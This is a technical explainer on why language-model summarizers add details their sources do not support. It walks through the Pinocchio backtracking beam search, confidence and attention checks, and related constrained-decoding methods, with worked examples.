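# Constrained decoding with backtracking and abstention: stopping language models from writing what their source does not support

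## How a summarizer chooses words, and why it adds details the source lacks

Automatic summarization turns a long text into a short one that keeps its main content. An extractive summary copies phrases or whole sentences from the source document, while an abstractive summary rewords it. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, write fluent abstractive summaries and answer questions about documents that a user supplies. In both tasks they sometimes add details that the document does not support, which researchers call hallucinations.

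*Don't Say What You Don't Know* (King, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example. A news story from Northern Ireland was about some tablets that police described as "as yet unidentified" and a 14-year-old who needed hospital treatment. BART, a summarizer from Facebook, wrote that the police had described "potentially lethal" ecstasy tablets. Nobody in the story had named the drug, and the phrase "potentially lethal", which BART put in quotation marks, does not appear in it.

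Some remedies work during decoding, the stage at which a program turns the model's predictions into text. Constrained decoding forbids some of the continuations the model could otherwise write. The decoders discussed here forbid words that show no sign of being based on the source, remove words already written when no acceptable next word remains, and may end up returning nothing. King and colleagues' algorithm, Pinocchio, adds all of this to a standard search procedure, which needs explaining first.

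### Tokens, probabilities and entropy

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word: common words usually take one, and a rare surname may take several. At each step the model takes in the source *x* and the tokens written so far, and it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens of thousands. These probabilities add up to one, and together they form the next-token distribution. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens actually written gives the probability of the whole summary:

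P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Entropy measures how spread out a next-token distribution is. If p(v) is the probability of token v, then

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that only four tokens have any real chance. If one of them has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17 (with natural logarithms). If all four have probability 0.25, it is about 1.39. Low entropy therefore goes with a strong favorite. It does not reveal why the favorite is strong, which might be because the source settles the word or because the training text nearly always used it in that spot.

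### Greedy decoding, sampling and beam search

The simplest decoder, called greedy, writes the most probable token, adds it to the model's input, and repeats. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so two runs on the same document can give different summaries. Lowering a setting called temperature concentrates the draws on the most probable tokens, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

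Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text, because a highly probable first word may lead to improbable continuations. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the B most probable partial texts and extending them all. In the example below, B = 2 and a summary of a football transfer has reached "The club have signed". The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| First word | Probability | Next word | Probability | Product |
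|---|---|---|---|---|
| midfielder | 0.5 | Scott | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| midfielder | 0.5 | Brian | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| midfielder | 0.5 | Graham | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| striker | 0.4 | Graham | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| striker | 0.4 | Brian | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Graham | 0.1 | (dropped) | | |

A greedy decoder writes "midfielder Scott", whose token probabilities multiply to 0.20. Beam search keeps both "midfielder" and "striker" after the first step, compares their five extensions, and continues from the best two, "striker Graham" at 0.36 and "midfielder Scott" at 0.20. Once B texts have reached an end marker, the decoder usually adjusts their scores for length, because each extra token multiplies the product by another number below one. It then returns the text with the best score.

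However, if the article gives the player's surname and no position, the dropped row, "Graham", was the only supported way to begin, and the search discarded it at the first step. Beam search is better than greedy decoding at finding probable text, but this doesn't help when the probable text is unsupported.

### Attention from the output to the source

The next-token distribution depends on the source through a mechanism called attention. BART has two halves: an encoder that turns each source token into a list of numbers (a vector), and a decoder half that writes the summary. Before each new token, the decoder half computes a query vector q and compares it with a key vector kⱼ for every source position j. The comparison yields weights

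aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d),

where d is the length of the vectors. The weights add up to one, and they set how much each source position contributes to the prediction. BART performs many such computations side by side, in units called heads, and does so again in every layer of the network. There is thus no single list of attended words, and anyone who uses attention as a clue has to choose which heads and layers to read. Most recent chat models have no separate encoder. The source and the answer form one long sequence, and the answer attends back to the part that holds the source.

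When a model writes "Graham" with most of its attention on "Graham" in the article, the word probably came from there. Heavy attention to a sentence while the model writes "midfielder" is weaker evidence that the word came from the article. It shows that the sentence influenced the prediction, but a sentence about a transfer can lead the model to predict "midfielder" without mentioning a position.

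### Support is different from truth

The football example comes from a real article, which King and colleagues use throughout their account of the problem. According to the article, a 29-year-old Scot named Graham, who had joined Hibs (the Edinburgh club Hibernian) in August 2016, had signed a two-year contract with "the Gloucestershire outfit". In the reference summary, a human-written text treated as the correct answer, Cheltenham Town had signed "Hibernian striker Brian Graham on a free transfer". All of that was true, but the article didn't contain the words "Brian" or "striker" or mention a fee.

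So the reference summary is accurate but still partly hallucinated by the definition used here. Consistency means agreement with the source, whether or not the source is right. If the reporter had got the length of the contract wrong, a summary that repeated the mistake would have been consistent but false.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) argue in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* that human writers often add outside facts on purpose, to give context, while models more often fabricate them, and that checking against the source alone penalizes both. In their tests this mattered for one dataset of five, a collection of science news whose instructions invited writers to explain technical terms. The human summaries in that dataset scored below the average of five models when checked only against the source, but recovered when the checkers also used outside knowledge. This objection to source-only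 checking has some force for popular science, but much less for a medical record or a contract, where the reader needs to know what the document contains. In any case, a decoder that has only the source to compare with can test whether a summary is consistent with the source, but not whether an added fact is true.

### Filling the slot

In BART's summary of the Graham article, Cheltenham signed "Hibernian midfielder Scott Graham on loan until the end of the season". The sentence has the same structure as the reference summary, but the first name, the position and the terms of the deal are all wrong.

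King and colleagues trace errors like these to the training data. A summarizer learns from pairs of articles and reference summaries, and training adjusts the model to make each reference summary as probable as possible given its article. It does this by minimizing −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens of the references. This sum doesn't take into account whether the article contained the word. If the reference has "striker" and the article doesn't, the training step still raises the probability of "striker", or at least of football positions in general. After enough such pairs, the model has learned to include a player's position when it summarizes a signing, even if the article doesn't mention it.

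Of 43 reference summaries of player signings, all gave the player's full name, 88% gave the position and 78% gave the length of the deal. If a model has learned these proportions and its decoder returns the most probable summary, the summary will include "midfielder" whenever that value is more probable than leaving the position out, which has a probability of only about 12%.

A guess can beat omission even with no support from the article. If the article gave no hint of the player's position and the model split the 88% evenly among goalkeeper, defender, midfielder and striker, each would get 22%, which is more than the 12% for omission. A position needs only a 14% chance of being right (0.12 divided by 0.88) to beat omission, whereas picking one of the four at random would be right 25% of the time. King and colleagues make the general point that the most probable output can include a guess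 to which the model assigns a lower probability than chance. No summary in the sample omitted the full name, so the model will supply some first name however doubtful it is. For the length of the deal, which 22% of summaries omitted, the winning guess would need about a 28% chance of being right.

Sampling from the same model would not fix this, because about 88 out of 100 summaries would still name a position, as in the training set. Decoding for the most probable text raises that number toward 100.

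The probability that the slot F has the value "midfielder" is the sum of the probabilities of all possible summaries that contain that value, but a decoder returns only one summary. The argument therefore depends on King and colleagues' explicit assumption that whenever one value has a higher total probability than another, the most probable summary with the first value is also more probable than the most probable summary with the second. Leaving the slot out of the summary also counts as a value.

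This assumption can fail when a value's probability is spread over many wordings. Suppose "midfielder" has a total probability of 0.30, split equally among ten phrasings at 0.03 each, while omitting the position has a total of 0.12, of which 0.10 belongs to one stock sentence. The most probable single summary then omits the position, although "midfielder" has the higher total. King and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that swapping a likelier value into an otherwise unchanged sentence would often give a likelier sentence. This defense is convincing when the choice is between "midfielder" and "striker". But the argument depends on the choice between "midfielder" and omission, where the defense is weaker because dropping a detail can change the shape of the sentence. Their derivation also ignores rescoring for length and the possibility that beam search discards the best summary along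 the way. They use the assumption only to explain the problem, and Pinocchio does not depend on it.

One of the three errors fits the account poorly. The article said the deal was for two years, but BART wrote "on loan until the end of the season", a common phrase that contradicted the source. King and colleagues allow for such cases. They suggest that models also learn spurious links between source and summary, and they expect hallucination to be more complicated than the one mechanism they analyze.

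### Evidence from the training summaries

The first thing to establish is that reference summaries really do contain unsupported details, and King and colleagues checked this in three datasets.

XSum pairs BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries that are closer to headlines. The summaries are abstractive and highly formulaic. The data is slightly noisy, with some articles in Welsh and the notice "All pictures are copyrighted" in 44 of the reference summaries used for training and validation. CNN/Daily Mail uses the bullet points that accompanied the original articles as summaries, which are longer than XSum's and mostly extractive. The authors built the third dataset, scientific concept descriptions (SCD), which has 47,570 training pairs. Its references are the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about scientific concepts, and its sources are the papers those articles cite. The authors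 could extract the body text of only about 57% of the cited papers and used titles and abstracts for the rest, so the model may not receive all the text that supports a description. The training pairs are mostly biomedical, but SCD also has a separate test set drawn from computer science papers, without reference summaries.

Each summary word that did not occur in the source was checked by hand, and it counted as unsupported if a reader could not deduce its meaning from the source.

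| Dataset | Summary words absent from the source | Words judged unsupported | Examples judged | Agreement between annotators (Cohen's κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 17.18% | 1.57% | 20 | 0.571 |
| XSum | 49.88% | 17.78% | 20 | 0.728 |
| SCD | 60.16% | 23.84% | 10 | 0.414 |

Cohen's κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Most of the new words are harmless rewording, so counting them is a poor substitute for reading. Still, a training set in which roughly one word in five or six lacks support repeatedly trains a model to add facts that are not in the source.

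Ten or twenty examples are enough to trust the wide gap between CNN/Daily Mail and the other two datasets, but not the gap between XSum and SCD, particularly with agreement on SCD as low as 0.414. In one hard case, a medical text described severe and sometimes fatal allergic reactions to bee and wasp stings, and the reference added that many people keenly avoid the insects. Annotators disagreed on whether this follows from the text. The method also examines only words missing from the source, so it would not catch a summary that recombined the article's own words into a false statement.

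### Evidence from BART's output

If a model falls back on common values when the article gives none, those values should be more common in its output than in the training summaries. King and colleagues found that player positions that were frequent in training were even more frequent in BART's summaries. Rarer positions still appeared, which they interpreted as a sign of the spurious links mentioned above, where something in an article makes the model more likely to write "goalkeeper" without supporting it.

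They found the same bias toward frequent wording across phrases of all kinds. They counted every two- and three-word sequence in BART's XSum summaries and in the human ones, then plotted frequency against rank on logarithmic scales. BART's line was flatter, with frequent phrases making up too much of the output, and the difference in slope was statistically significant.

On its own, the overuse of stock phrases is weaker evidence for the slot account than it looks, because other accounts predict it too. A decoder that searches for the most probable text would overuse stock phrases even if the source supported every detail in every summary.

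In a small experiment, BART summarized nine versions of a three-sentence story about a fire that destroyed a building and killed a number of people. The versions combined three made-up locations with three types of building. The summaries were plausible but unsupported. All nine hallucinated the location, eight added arrests or hospital patients, and three attributed details to the police or the fire service. News summaries of fires often include these elements, but the story contained none of them apart from the made-up place names. Other trials tested whether BART had learned that the Conte who coached Italy's football team was Antonio Conte, or only that "Antonio" goes with "Conte". The results pointed strongly to the second.

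Formulas in the output tell the same story. One pattern, in which someone of a given age who died has now been named, matched 47 of the references in the training and validation data. BART produced four summaries of that form on the test set, and none of the four was fully consistent with its article. (The authors found this pattern by looking at cases where BART's wording matched the reference much better than Pinocchio's did, so it is not a random sample.)

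King and colleagues did not test their explanation directly by removing the unsupported details from the reference summaries, retraining BART, and checking whether the guesses disappeared. Their explanation is plausible and agrees with several observations, but it is still a conjecture, as they say themselves.

### Guessing with clean data

The slot argument attributes the added details to bad training summaries, but fixing those summaries may not eliminate the problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model fitted to error-free training data should still produce some errors.

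Their proof compares writing with a simpler task, telling valid statements from invalid ones. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible texts that contain an error. Any language model can double as a classifier: call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. Test that classifier on a mixture, half of it real training examples and half random errors, and let err_class be the share it gets wrong. Then the share of errors in the model's own writing obeys

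err ≥ 2 · err_class − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each correct one. The term δ measures how far the model's total probability for the texts above the threshold differs from their true share, and ordinary likelihood training tends to keep it small. When both terms are small, a model that cannot tell right statements from wrong ones will write wrong ones. For facts that follow no pattern, we can estimate how many. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

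The theorem covers all kinds of errors, but its birthday case is about recalling facts, and a summarizer has the facts in front of it. The same problem arises when a summary reaches a slot that requires a first name the article lacks. That name is an arbitrary fact, like a birthday, and nothing in the article shows whether it should be "Brian" or "Scott".

Kalai and colleagues then ask why later training, which is meant to remove confident falsehoods, leaves so many. They attribute this to how people score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know", so an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. This is the same calculation as in the football example, with a threshold of zero instead of 12%. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave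 partial credit. They propose stating a confidence target t in each test question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 90%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it is harder to judge how much it explains about summaries. It identifies the best strategy for a given scoring rule but doesn't show how strongly test scores shape the training of any particular model. None of the ten benchmarks mainly tests summarization, and a summary, unlike an answer to a short exam question, can leave out a doubtful detail and still be useful. The argument also doesn't make hallucination unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program which answers a fixed set of questions from a database, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", never hallucinates,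 though it often declines to answer.

### How often current models do it

Models newer and larger than BART still add details their source lacks. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) measured how often 35 models fabricated when answering questions from supplied documents. With about 32,000 tokens of context, the shortest and easiest setting, only 7 of the 35 had a fabrication rate below 10%, even counting each model's lowest rate at any temperature and on any hardware. GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate, 1.19%. Most models fabricated more often as the context grew longer.

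The same study found that Qwen models of several sizes fabricated at rates of 20 to 27%. It concludes that resistance to fabrication comes largely from training, not simply from larger model size. This fits both explanations above, which attribute fabrication to what training rewards.

The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates for twelve models writing from a supplied source. The rates, scored by an automated judge, range from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier. Liu and colleagues tested newer ones by having people rate summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models against human-written ones, without knowing which was which. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and informativeness, on a five-point scale, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored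 higher than the human writers on coherence.

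## Beam search that rejects unsupported tokens

Pinocchio uses a trained summarizer, such as BART, and changes only the beam search. The modified search checks whether the source supports the best-scoring continuations, backtracks when all of them fail, and limits how many times it can backtrack.

### The algorithm step by step

The pseudocode that King and colleagues give for this search keeps track of four things:

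- the beam, which holds up to B partial texts and at first contains only a start marker;
- R, the set of rejected texts, which is empty at first;
- the completed summaries;
- η, the number of times the search has gone back, which starts at zero.

The search also needs a limit N on η and a support check that returns 1 or 0 for each candidate text. A candidate passes the check if it meets any one of eight tests, which are based on the model's confidence, its attention to the source and word frequency. As in ordinary beam search, the score of a partial text is the probability the model gives it.

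The algorithm repeats these steps until it has B completed summaries:

1. Extend every text in the beam by every token in the vocabulary, and leave out any result that is already in R.
2. Keep the 2B extensions with the best scores.
3. Run the support check on each of these 2B candidates, and add the failures to R.
4. If at least one candidate passed, make the B best unfinished ones the new beam. A candidate that ends in the end marker joins the completed summaries if it scores higher than the lowest text in the new beam. Return to step 1.
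5. If none passed and η has reached N, stop and return nothing.
6. If none passed and η is still below N, add to R the texts that the failed candidates extended. Delete the last token from every text in the beam, add one to η, and return to step 1.

Once B summaries are complete, the algorithm returns the best of them.

R contains partial texts, not single words, and the search never removes them. Once "have signed midfielder" is in R, the search can't write "midfielder" directly after "have signed" again, but it can still consider the word later in the sentence and will check it again there.

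Step 6 also adds the prefix to R so that the search doesn't immediately choose it again. If "have signed Hibernian" leads to a dead end, the search returns to "have signed", where "Hibernian" probably still has the best score. Barring the prefix forces a different choice, but it also rules out every sentence that begins with that prefix.

If the check returns 1 for every candidate, the algorithm reduces to ordinary beam search. Step 3 adds nothing to R, and steps 5 and 6 never run because at least one candidate always passes. R therefore stays empty, so step 1 has nothing to leave out. The algorithm then only extends the texts, ranks them and keeps the best B.

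Even without rejections, having 2B candidates ensures that at least B unfinished ones remain to fill the beam, because each of the B texts has only one extension that ends in the end marker. Rejections remove this guarantee. If 11 out of 12 candidates fail, the new beam contains a single text, although it can fill up again at the next step.

The counter η covers the whole summary, so a long output has more chances to use up the limit than a short one. King and colleagues do not give the value of N they used. Taken literally, their pseudocode also returns nothing when the search reaches the limit after completing some summaries but fewer than B.

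### A worked example

The example below and its probabilities are invented. It uses the Graham article from the previous section, which gives the player's surname and mentions "Hibs" but doesn't give his position. B is 2, so the algorithm tests four candidates per round. Each word counts as one token. The beam contains only "have signed", which can happen after earlier rejections. The scores leave out the probability of the text up to that point because all the candidates share it.

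After "have signed", the model gives "Hibernian" a probability of 0.60, "midfielder" 0.15, "striker" 0.10, "Graham" 0.05, "defender" 0.04, "goalkeeper" 0.03 and "winger" 0.02. After "Hibernian", it gives "midfielder" 0.40, "striker" 0.25, "defender" 0.15, "goalkeeper" 0.10 and "player" 0.05. Suppose the check rejects every playing position and accepts everything else.

| Round | Candidates tested, with scores | Passed | Beam afterwards | Added to R | η |
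|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | signed Hibernian 0.60; signed midfielder 0.15; signed striker 0.10; signed Graham 0.05 | signed Hibernian; signed Graham | signed Hibernian; signed Graham | signed midfielder; signed striker | 0 |
| 2 | signed Hibernian midfielder 0.24; signed Hibernian striker 0.15; signed Hibernian defender 0.09; signed Hibernian goalkeeper 0.06 | none | signed | all four candidates; signed Hibernian | 1 |
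| 3 | signed Graham 0.05; signed defender 0.04; signed goalkeeper 0.03; signed winger 0.02 | signed Graham | signed Graham | signed defender; signed goalkeeper; signed winger | 1 |
| 4 | signed Graham from 0.025; signed Graham on 0.020; signed Graham for 0.0025; signed Graham to 0.001 | all four | signed Graham from; signed Graham on | nothing | 1 |

Ordinary beam search would have kept "signed Hibernian midfielder" and "signed Hibernian striker" after the second round, and the summary would have named a position that the article doesn't mention. Pinocchio avoids this but drops "Hibernian", which is supported. The word passed the check in round 1, but Pinocchio then added it to R because of the words the model predicted after it. If the search continues with "signed Graham on a two-year contract", the summary will be consistent with the article but won't mention the player's old club. If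 it continues with "signed Graham from", "Hibernian" can still appear, since R bars only the text "have signed Hibernian".

The search also had to write "Graham" twice, because step 6 shortens every text in the beam, including those that had caused no trouble, and both texts went back to "have signed". The search could add "Graham" again because none of the four failed candidates extended "have signed Graham", so that text stayed out of R.

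King and colleagues' prose description is stricter here than their pseudocode. It says that the search removes the last token from each text in the beam, then predicts again with those tokens barred. On that reading, "Graham" would be barred too, and round 3 would test "defender", "goalkeeper", "winger" and a fourth, less probable word. Unless the fourth word passed, the search would hit a second dead end and go back past "signed".

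Backtracking can also lose supported text because the algorithm keeps no copy of earlier beams and only shortens the current texts. Suppose the beam once held "have signed" and "have bought", and both current texts grew from "have signed". Backtracking can then recover "have signed" but not "have bought", even if "have bought" would have led to a fully supported sentence.

### What "no supported continuation" means

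In round 2 of the example, a supported continuation, "Have signed Hibernian player", went untested. Its score of 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 ranked fifth, and the algorithm tests only the top four. "Have signed Graham from", at 0.025, ranked lower and also went untested. A dead end in Pinocchio therefore means that the 2B best-scoring candidates all failed, but others in the vocabulary might have passed.

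For the scientific descriptions in SCD, King and colleagues set B to 6, which gives 12 candidates per step. These are the most probable continuations across all six texts in the beam, so all 12 can come from one very probable text. The search then doesn't examine acceptable continuations of the less probable texts, however natural they would be.

The search could go further down the list. The failed candidates are already in R, so repeating steps 1 to 3 without going back would bring up the next 2B. Barring the prefix puts those lower-ranked tokens out of reach. One reason to stop early is that low-ranked tokens are more likely to read badly. Another is that one successful test out of eight is enough to pass, so a longer list gives an unsupported token more chances to get through by accident. King and colleagues report no experiments with a longer list, so it is unclear whether 2B is a good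 place to stop.

CoBa, a later decoder, is similar in design to Pinocchio, though Liu, Wan and colleagues (2023) write in *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* that they learned of Pinocchio only after finishing their paper. With its setting for the model Flan-T5, the simpler version of CoBa rejects any token with a probability below 0.2. Probabilities add up to one, so at most five tokens can reach that level. If CoBa finds none and hits a dead end, it has effectively ruled out the whole vocabulary. Pinocchio's tests also look at attention and word frequency, so a token of any rank might pass, and rejecting a short list of likely tokens doesn't rule out the rest.

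Dead ends are fairly rare in the runs that produce a summary. King and colleagues report that these runs backtracked an average of 0.15 times on XSum, 0.23 times on SCD and 0.0003 times on the mostly extractive CNN/Daily Mail. Because a run can only backtrack a whole number of times, at least 84% of the successful runs on XSum and 77% of those on SCD never backtracked. In those runs, any change from BART's output came from rejecting some candidates while others passed. The averages exclude the runs that Pinocchio abandoned, which probably backtracked more often.

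### When the model will only write a first name

On XSum, the search fails in one predictable case, when an article refers to someone as "Mr" or "Ms" with a surname. If the reference summary mentions that person, it always gives the first name. BART has learned to always guess a first name too, and it is frequently wrong. The support check often catches the invented name, but BART can predict practically nothing except a first name at that point, so rejecting "Scott" just leads to another guess, such as "Brian".

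*Improving the Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization via Entity Coverage Control* (2022) gives an example of what the candidates look like. An article referred to a football captain as Anderson, and BART's summary called him Gary Anderson, although his first name was Steven. The researchers then had BART fill in a gap before the surname. From the first sentence alone, its top five guesses were Paul, Mark, Tom, James and Ryan. With the full article, Steven came fourth, behind Craig, Gary and Kier. Even Steven would have been unsupported, because the article didn't contain that name.

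Summarizers other than BART do this too. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) lists the names that several summarizers hallucinate most often, and many of them arise when a model adds a first name to someone the source mentions without one.

Going back a token doesn't solve the problem, probably because a different wording of the same news still leads to the slot for the full name. This slot is harder to avoid than the one for the player's position, because all of the reference summaries of signings included the full name, while some left out the position.

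King and colleagues therefore handle this case outside the search. When the check rejects a token and spaCy, a language-processing library, identifies it as a name, their program writes "Mr" or "Ms" instead. The model can then continue with the surname. This is reasonable for a dataset with such a regular pattern, but the title can imply a gender that the source does not support. For real applications they recommend a gender-neutral title, since a first name is not enough to infer gender. They give no separate results for the rule, so we can't tell how much of Pinocchio's improvement on XSum depends on it.

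### Requiring words instead of rejecting them

Earlier work on constrained decoding mostly dealt with the opposite problem of making sure that certain words appear in the output. King and colleagues describe Pinocchio as a version of this older method that identifies its constraints during decoding and can backtrack.

In an example from *Guided Open Vocabulary Image Captioning with Constrained Beam Search* (2016), a caption must include "chair" or "chairs", and also "desk" or "table". The decoder keeps a separate beam for each combination of requirements a caption can have met so far. Each additional requirement can double the number of beams, so ten required words can need 1,024. Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, group the texts by how many required tokens they contain, which reduces the number of beams for ten tokens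 to 11. Post and Vilar (2018), in *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation*, divide one beam of fixed size among the groups. Their decoder doesn't allow a text to end until it contains every required word.

In all of these systems, the constraints come from outside the search. In one of Hokamp and Liu's experiments, a simulated user corrected machine translations by supplying missing phrases of up to three words from a human translation. After three rounds of corrections, the English–German score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the human translation, had risen from 18.44 to 43.92. Some rise was inevitable because the phrases came from the same text used for scoring. Still, the method works best in cases like this, where someone already knows part of the right answer. A similar example for Hugging Face's *constrained beam search*,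 an add-on for the company's Transformers library, forces the formal pronoun "Sie" into a German translation of "How old are you?"

A decoder can always satisfy a requirement of this kind by writing the word next, however low its probability, so it never needs to backtrack or return nothing. Pinocchio may have to do either, because its list of forbidden texts grows as it writes and every candidate it tests may be forbidden.

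Both approaches can discard supported texts early because they are improbable. *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (Papay and Klinger, 2026) shows that Hokamp and Liu's method tends to place common required words first and leave rare ones until late in the sentence. A text that already contains a rare word usually scores lower than one that contains a common word, and the two compete because they have met the same number of requirements. Papay and Klinger correct for this by lowering each text's log-probability by an estimate of how much its remaining required words will reduce it. In their experiments, the correction removed the bias and also found more probable sentences. In the invented example, "have signed Graham from" similarly lost its place to more probable texts, but Pinocchio can't use this correction directly because it has no list of words still to come.

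In *Constrained Abstractive Summarization*, Mao, Ren and colleagues (2020) used required words to try to reduce hallucination in summaries. Their system first writes an ordinary summary. A separate model then picks up to three key phrases from the source, and any that the summary lacks become required words when Post and Vilar's decoder writes a second version. Three expert annotators compared the two versions for 50 articles and judged the constrained summary better in 34% of cases, about the same in 52% and worse in 14%. These figures reflect more than consistency with the source, because a summary could also count as better for adding information that the reference summary supported.

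Their examples show how a word from the source can still end up in a false sentence. In a summary about a royal tour, the model was forced to include "camilla". It had already mentioned the Duchess of Cornwall but didn't connect the name with her, and wrote of "their son camilla". In a summary about the royal yacht Britannia, it finished the sentence without the required name and then added "britannia" as a separate word at the end.

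Requiring a word also does not prevent unsupported words around it. In a summary of a story about an assault, requiring the word "three" corrected the number of attackers from two, and Mao and colleagues list the new summary as consistent. But it still placed the attack in Glasgow, while the reference summary placed it in Edinburgh.

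## Model confidence as a sign of support

Two of Pinocchio's eight tests use the model's confidence. The idea is that a model is more likely to be right when it strongly favors one next token. King and colleagues also cite Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020), who found that low next-token entropy is a sign that a summarizer is copying from its source.

### The two checks

A token passes the first check if it is one of the model's two most probable next tokens and the entropy of the next-token distribution is below a threshold τ. King and colleagues set τ to 1.0 for XSum and 0.75 for SCD after inspecting a few samples.

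Entropy describes the whole distribution, so the two most likely candidates always pass or fail together. If "midfielder" has a probability of 0.97 and "striker" comes second with 0.01, both pass. This can matter after backtracking, because if the search has barred "midfielder" for leading to a dead end, "striker" can take its place despite its low probability.

The second check counts how many of the ten most probable next tokens match the parts of the source that the model is attending to most. These parts are five windows of text, each ten word pieces long. If s of the ten tokens are stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of"), the count must be at least (10 − s)/2. For example, three matches are enough when four of the tokens are stopwords, and none are needed when all ten are, so the check then always passes.

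As King and colleagues define it, this check gives the same result for every token the search tests at a given point. Suppose the ten predictions include no stopwords, and five of them ("Graham", "Hibs", "Dundee", "Ross" and "County") match the attended part of the football article. The check then passes every candidate at that point, including "midfielder", which matches nothing.

### Guessing a player's position

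Suppose BART is about to write the player's position, which the article doesn't mention. The table applies the entropy check to invented distributions over positions.

| Probabilities | Entropy (natural logarithm) | Below 1.0 (XSum)? | Below 0.75 (SCD)? | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | no | no | 2.00 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.22 | no | no | 1.76 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | yes | no | 1.36 |
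| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | yes | yes | 1.00 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | yes | yes | 0.24 |

All five are guesses, but three of them pass at the XSum threshold. The fourth row is the most worrying because a 50/50 guess between "midfielder" and "striker" passes at both thresholds. When there are four possible positions and the three less likely ones are equally likely, the most likely position needs a probability of about 0.67 to pass on XSum and about 0.79 on SCD.

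King and colleagues don't state the base of their logarithm, which affects the result. If they measured entropy in bits (base 2), the second, third and fourth rows would all fail at a threshold of 1.0, because the entropy has to be below the threshold and a coin toss has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. They probably used natural logarithms, the usual default in machine-learning software.

Pinocchio accepts any token that passes the entropy check, even one that appears nowhere in the source. A token that fails can still pass any of the other seven tests, so the check can only make Pinocchio more permissive. The most worrying error is therefore a confident guess, which the check would accept without support from the source.

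### The first token of a hallucination

CoBa's threshold applies to the token's probability instead of the entropy, and is 0.2 for Flan-T5 and 0.3 for LLaMA. To test whether low probability goes with hallucination, Liu and colleagues used Flan-T5 XL to compute the probability of each token in summaries where human annotators had marked the hallucinated passages. The average was about 0.2 at the start of a hallucination, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for tokens that were not hallucinated. The probabilities varied widely around these averages, which Liu and colleagues attribute to noise in the annotations and unnatural text in some of the summaries.

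Other summarizers wrote these summaries, including a fine-tuned BERT and a pointer-generator, an older type of network. Part of the low probability may therefore come from differences in word choice between Flan-T5 and those models. When CoBa runs, it tests tokens that its own model ranks highly, and hallucinations among those probably have higher probabilities than the measurement suggests. The average probability at the start of a hallucination is also about the same as the threshold for Flan-T5, and the probabilities vary widely, so some hallucinations would pass.

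A threshold of 0.2 accepts the favorite in every row of the table above, even the one-in-four guess. It works better for slots with many possible values, such as cities or first names, where no single guess is likely to reach 0.2.

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, examined how confident models are in their own hallucinations. They used RAGTruth, a dataset in which annotators marked the hallucinated spans in models' responses to supplied documents. For four models (three sizes of Llama 2 and one Mistral model), they recomputed the next-token distributions behind the responses and tested how well several measures separated hallucinated tokens from the rest.

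They report the results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated token has a higher score than a randomly chosen supported one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the first token of a hallucinated span, entropy had an AUROC of nearly 0.8 in all four models. For later tokens in the span, every measure was only slightly above 0.5. The median span was six to eight tokens long, so the measures barely distinguished most hallucinated tokens from supported ones.

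BART's summary of the Graham article suggests why. The model may have had low confidence when choosing between "on loan" and other ways to describe the deal. But "until the end of the season" is a stock phrase after "on loan", so the model can predict each of its words with high confidence even though the whole phrase is wrong.

Testing each token as the model writes it, and stopping at the first one that fails, has an advantage over averaging confidence across the finished sentence, because the average would mix one uncertain token with several confident ones. If the first token of a hallucination passes the test, the decoder is unlikely to detect the rest.

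*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) improves on averaging by using the full distribution of token entropies, including its extremes. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, the method detected hallucinations better than any other that needs only one pass and no access to the model's internals. But it is more reliable on longer texts, so it is better suited to judging a finished answer than to deciding on the next token.

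An AUROC of 0.8 also allows many mistakes. At that level, a threshold could catch 70% of the first tokens of hallucinated spans and flag 25% of supported tokens. In a summary with 40 supported tokens and one hallucinated span, this threshold would flag ten supported tokens on average and miss the start of the span 30% of the time. Snel and Oh found that detection of the first token varied a lot between responses, and they did not build a working detector.

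### Confident hallucinations

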